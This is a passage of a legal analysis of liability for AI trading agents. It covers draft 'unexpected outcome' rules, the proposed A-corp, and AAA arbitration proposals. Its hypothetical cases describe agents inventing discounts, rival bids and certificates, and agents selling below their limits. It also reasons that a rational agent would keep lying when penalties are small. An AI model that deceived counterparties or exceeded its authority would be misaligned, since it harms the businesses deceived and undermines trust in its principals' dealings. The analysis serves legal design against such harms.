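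A company is normally bound by what its system does, but under the draft it may not be bound by an "unexpected outcome". The draft offers three alternative definitions of that term. Option A covers actions outside the limits or purposes stated in the contract. Option B covers actions that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the kind of system and its purpose. Option C covers actions that depart from the limits or objectives the user set "in accordance with this contract".

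The choice affects both Case 3 and an honest sale at $41, just below the seller's secret $42 floor.

| Definition | Case 3 at $34.30, no price limit in the contract | Case 3 at $34.30, contract requires confirmation below $39.20 | Honest sale at $41, no price limit in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: the contract's limits | Expected | Unexpected | Expected |
| Option B: reasonable expectations | Uncertain | Probably unexpected | Expected |
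| Option C: the user's settings | Probably unexpected | Unexpected | Probably unexpected |

Option B is uncertain in Case 3 because a 30% discount on a large order is believable, and experiments have shown agents selling below their limits. The seller would reply that nobody expects an agent to honour a discount that its own records contradict.

Option C is the riskiest for an honest buyer because it could let the seller cancel the $41 sale over a setting the buyer never saw, which the rule on apparent authority prevents. The buyer could argue that a secret floor was not set "in accordance with" a contract that never mentioned one, but it should not have to rely on that. Unlike article 8 of the Model Law, none of the definitions requires the other party to have known that something was wrong.

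The draft then offers four versions of the rule that lets a company escape an unexpected action. Under the first, the action does not bind the company. The second requires the company to object promptly, but appears to release it only if the other side agrees, and a buyer who got a bargain has no reason to agree. The third requires prompt notice whether the company rejects or accepts the action, but does not say what happens if the company stays silent. The fourth fills that gap by binding a company that fails to give prompt notice. These rules apply only between the contracting companies, so a third company that has bought some of the sensors would have to rely on ordinary law.

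Option A with the fourth version is the best combination for the sensor companies. Both companies would know the $39.20 limit in advance, the $41 sale would stand, and the seller would have to object quickly to the $34.30 sale. The combination would also catch the $4.90 quote in Case 4.

The draft also has a weakness that could protect companies whose agents lie. It defines an agent's "actions" broadly enough to cover steps in a negotiation, including false statements. The buyer in Case 3 might therefore disown the invented discount as an unexpected outcome and argue that it made no misrepresentation. Companies that adopt these terms should add that a party is always responsible for its agent's statements of fact, even unexpected ones.

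### Registered AI corporations

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a more radical change, the "A-corp", a registered company that AI systems would run and humans would own. They worry that a victim will otherwise be unable to tell which of many short-lived, copied and interacting agents caused the harm, or who was behind it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. By law, it would have to disclose its owners, and every action would need a digital signature traceable to it.

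An A-corp could not avoid responsibility by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its role. It could give each agent a limited token, and the other side would check that a proposed deal fell within the token's limits. In Case 3, a $34.30 sale within those limits would be the A-corp's own act, and a sale outside them would have no legal effect, which would remove most of the dispute over apparent authority. The signatures would also record who had authorised what.

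The drawback is limited liability. A sensor company that deploys an agent directly is now liable with all its assets. If it moved the agent into an A-corp holding $50,000, the buyer's $220,000 claim could exhaust the A-corp and leave $170,000 unpaid. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners remain liable for wrongs they direct. They are also open to expanding owners' liability if that proves necessary. But a deceived buyer would also have to establish one of these grounds to recover from the owner what it can now claim directly. Minimum capital or insurance, or a guarantee from the owner, would reduce the problem.

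Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence AI systems themselves. They argue that agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so an agent running an A-corp will avoid conduct that could lose it those resources. That works only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose an invented rival bid brings in $30,000, victims discover one such lie in ten, and courts order only repayment. The expected cost of each lie is $3,000, so an agent that responded rationally to incentives would keep lying. Deterring it would take a penalty of more than $300,000 for each discovered lie, or a smaller one if victims discovered more of the lies.

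When one known manufacturer sells to another, their identities are rarely in doubt, so they have little need for the A-corp. It is more useful in an open market, where the seller may be an anonymous program that has disappeared by the time the sensors fail.

### What the American Arbitration Association proposes

McCormack and Hoffman, whose 2026 paper for the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) predicted costly and inconsistent court decisions, argue that the businesses building this market should create its legal infrastructure themselves. The AAA-ICDR compares the market to ordinary online commerce, which became dependable after it developed legal and operational structures that people could trust.

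The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, which summarises a companion paper by McCormack and David Fischer of Integra Ledger, lists four questions that a trustworthy system should answer: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they act, what the parties agreed, and how far the agent's authority extends. The answers would have settled much of the argument in Case 3, but the list omits whether a statement was true, which is the whole dispute in Case 1.

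The association and Integra Ledger have also launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for attaching legal terms to transactions between agents. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* says the protocol aims to make those terms easy to find and verify. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* says it is meant to work alongside existing payment protocols. A shared record of the terms would help even companies that never arbitrate. If each agent ended a negotiation by signing the same version of the price, quantity and warranties, neither company could later produce a different one.

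Arbitration has practical advantages for these disputes because the companies can choose an arbitrator who understands the technology, set a timetable for exchanging logs and agree how an expert should rerun an agent. An arbitration clause that the agents accepted would usually survive an allegation that one of them lied. Under *Prima Paint v. Flood & Conklin* (1967) in the United States and *Fiona Trust v Privalov* (2007) in England, a claim that fraud induced the contract as a whole normally goes to the arbitrator. If a company instead denies that any agreement was formed, an American court will generally decide that question first.

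Arbitration has greater disadvantages when one error reaches many customers. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (McCormack and Hoffman, Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) discusses the prospect of class actions over mistakes that agents repeat in thousands or even millions of transactions. If a seller's agent cites the same invented certificate to 3,000 small businesses and each loses $3,000, the total loss is $9 million, but few would pay a lawyer to pursue $3,000 alone. An arbitration clause that bars group claims could leave most of them without a practical remedy. The US Supreme Court enforced such a clause against merchants in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), even though proving an individual claim would have cost more than a merchant could hope to recover.

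Arbitrators' decisions are also usually private, so they would do little to settle the legal questions for anyone else. An arbitrator generally has power only over companies that agreed to arbitrate, so if the seller wants its developer to share the cost of a false certificate in the same proceedings, it needs the developer's consent. That consent is easiest to get when the seller first buys the agent.
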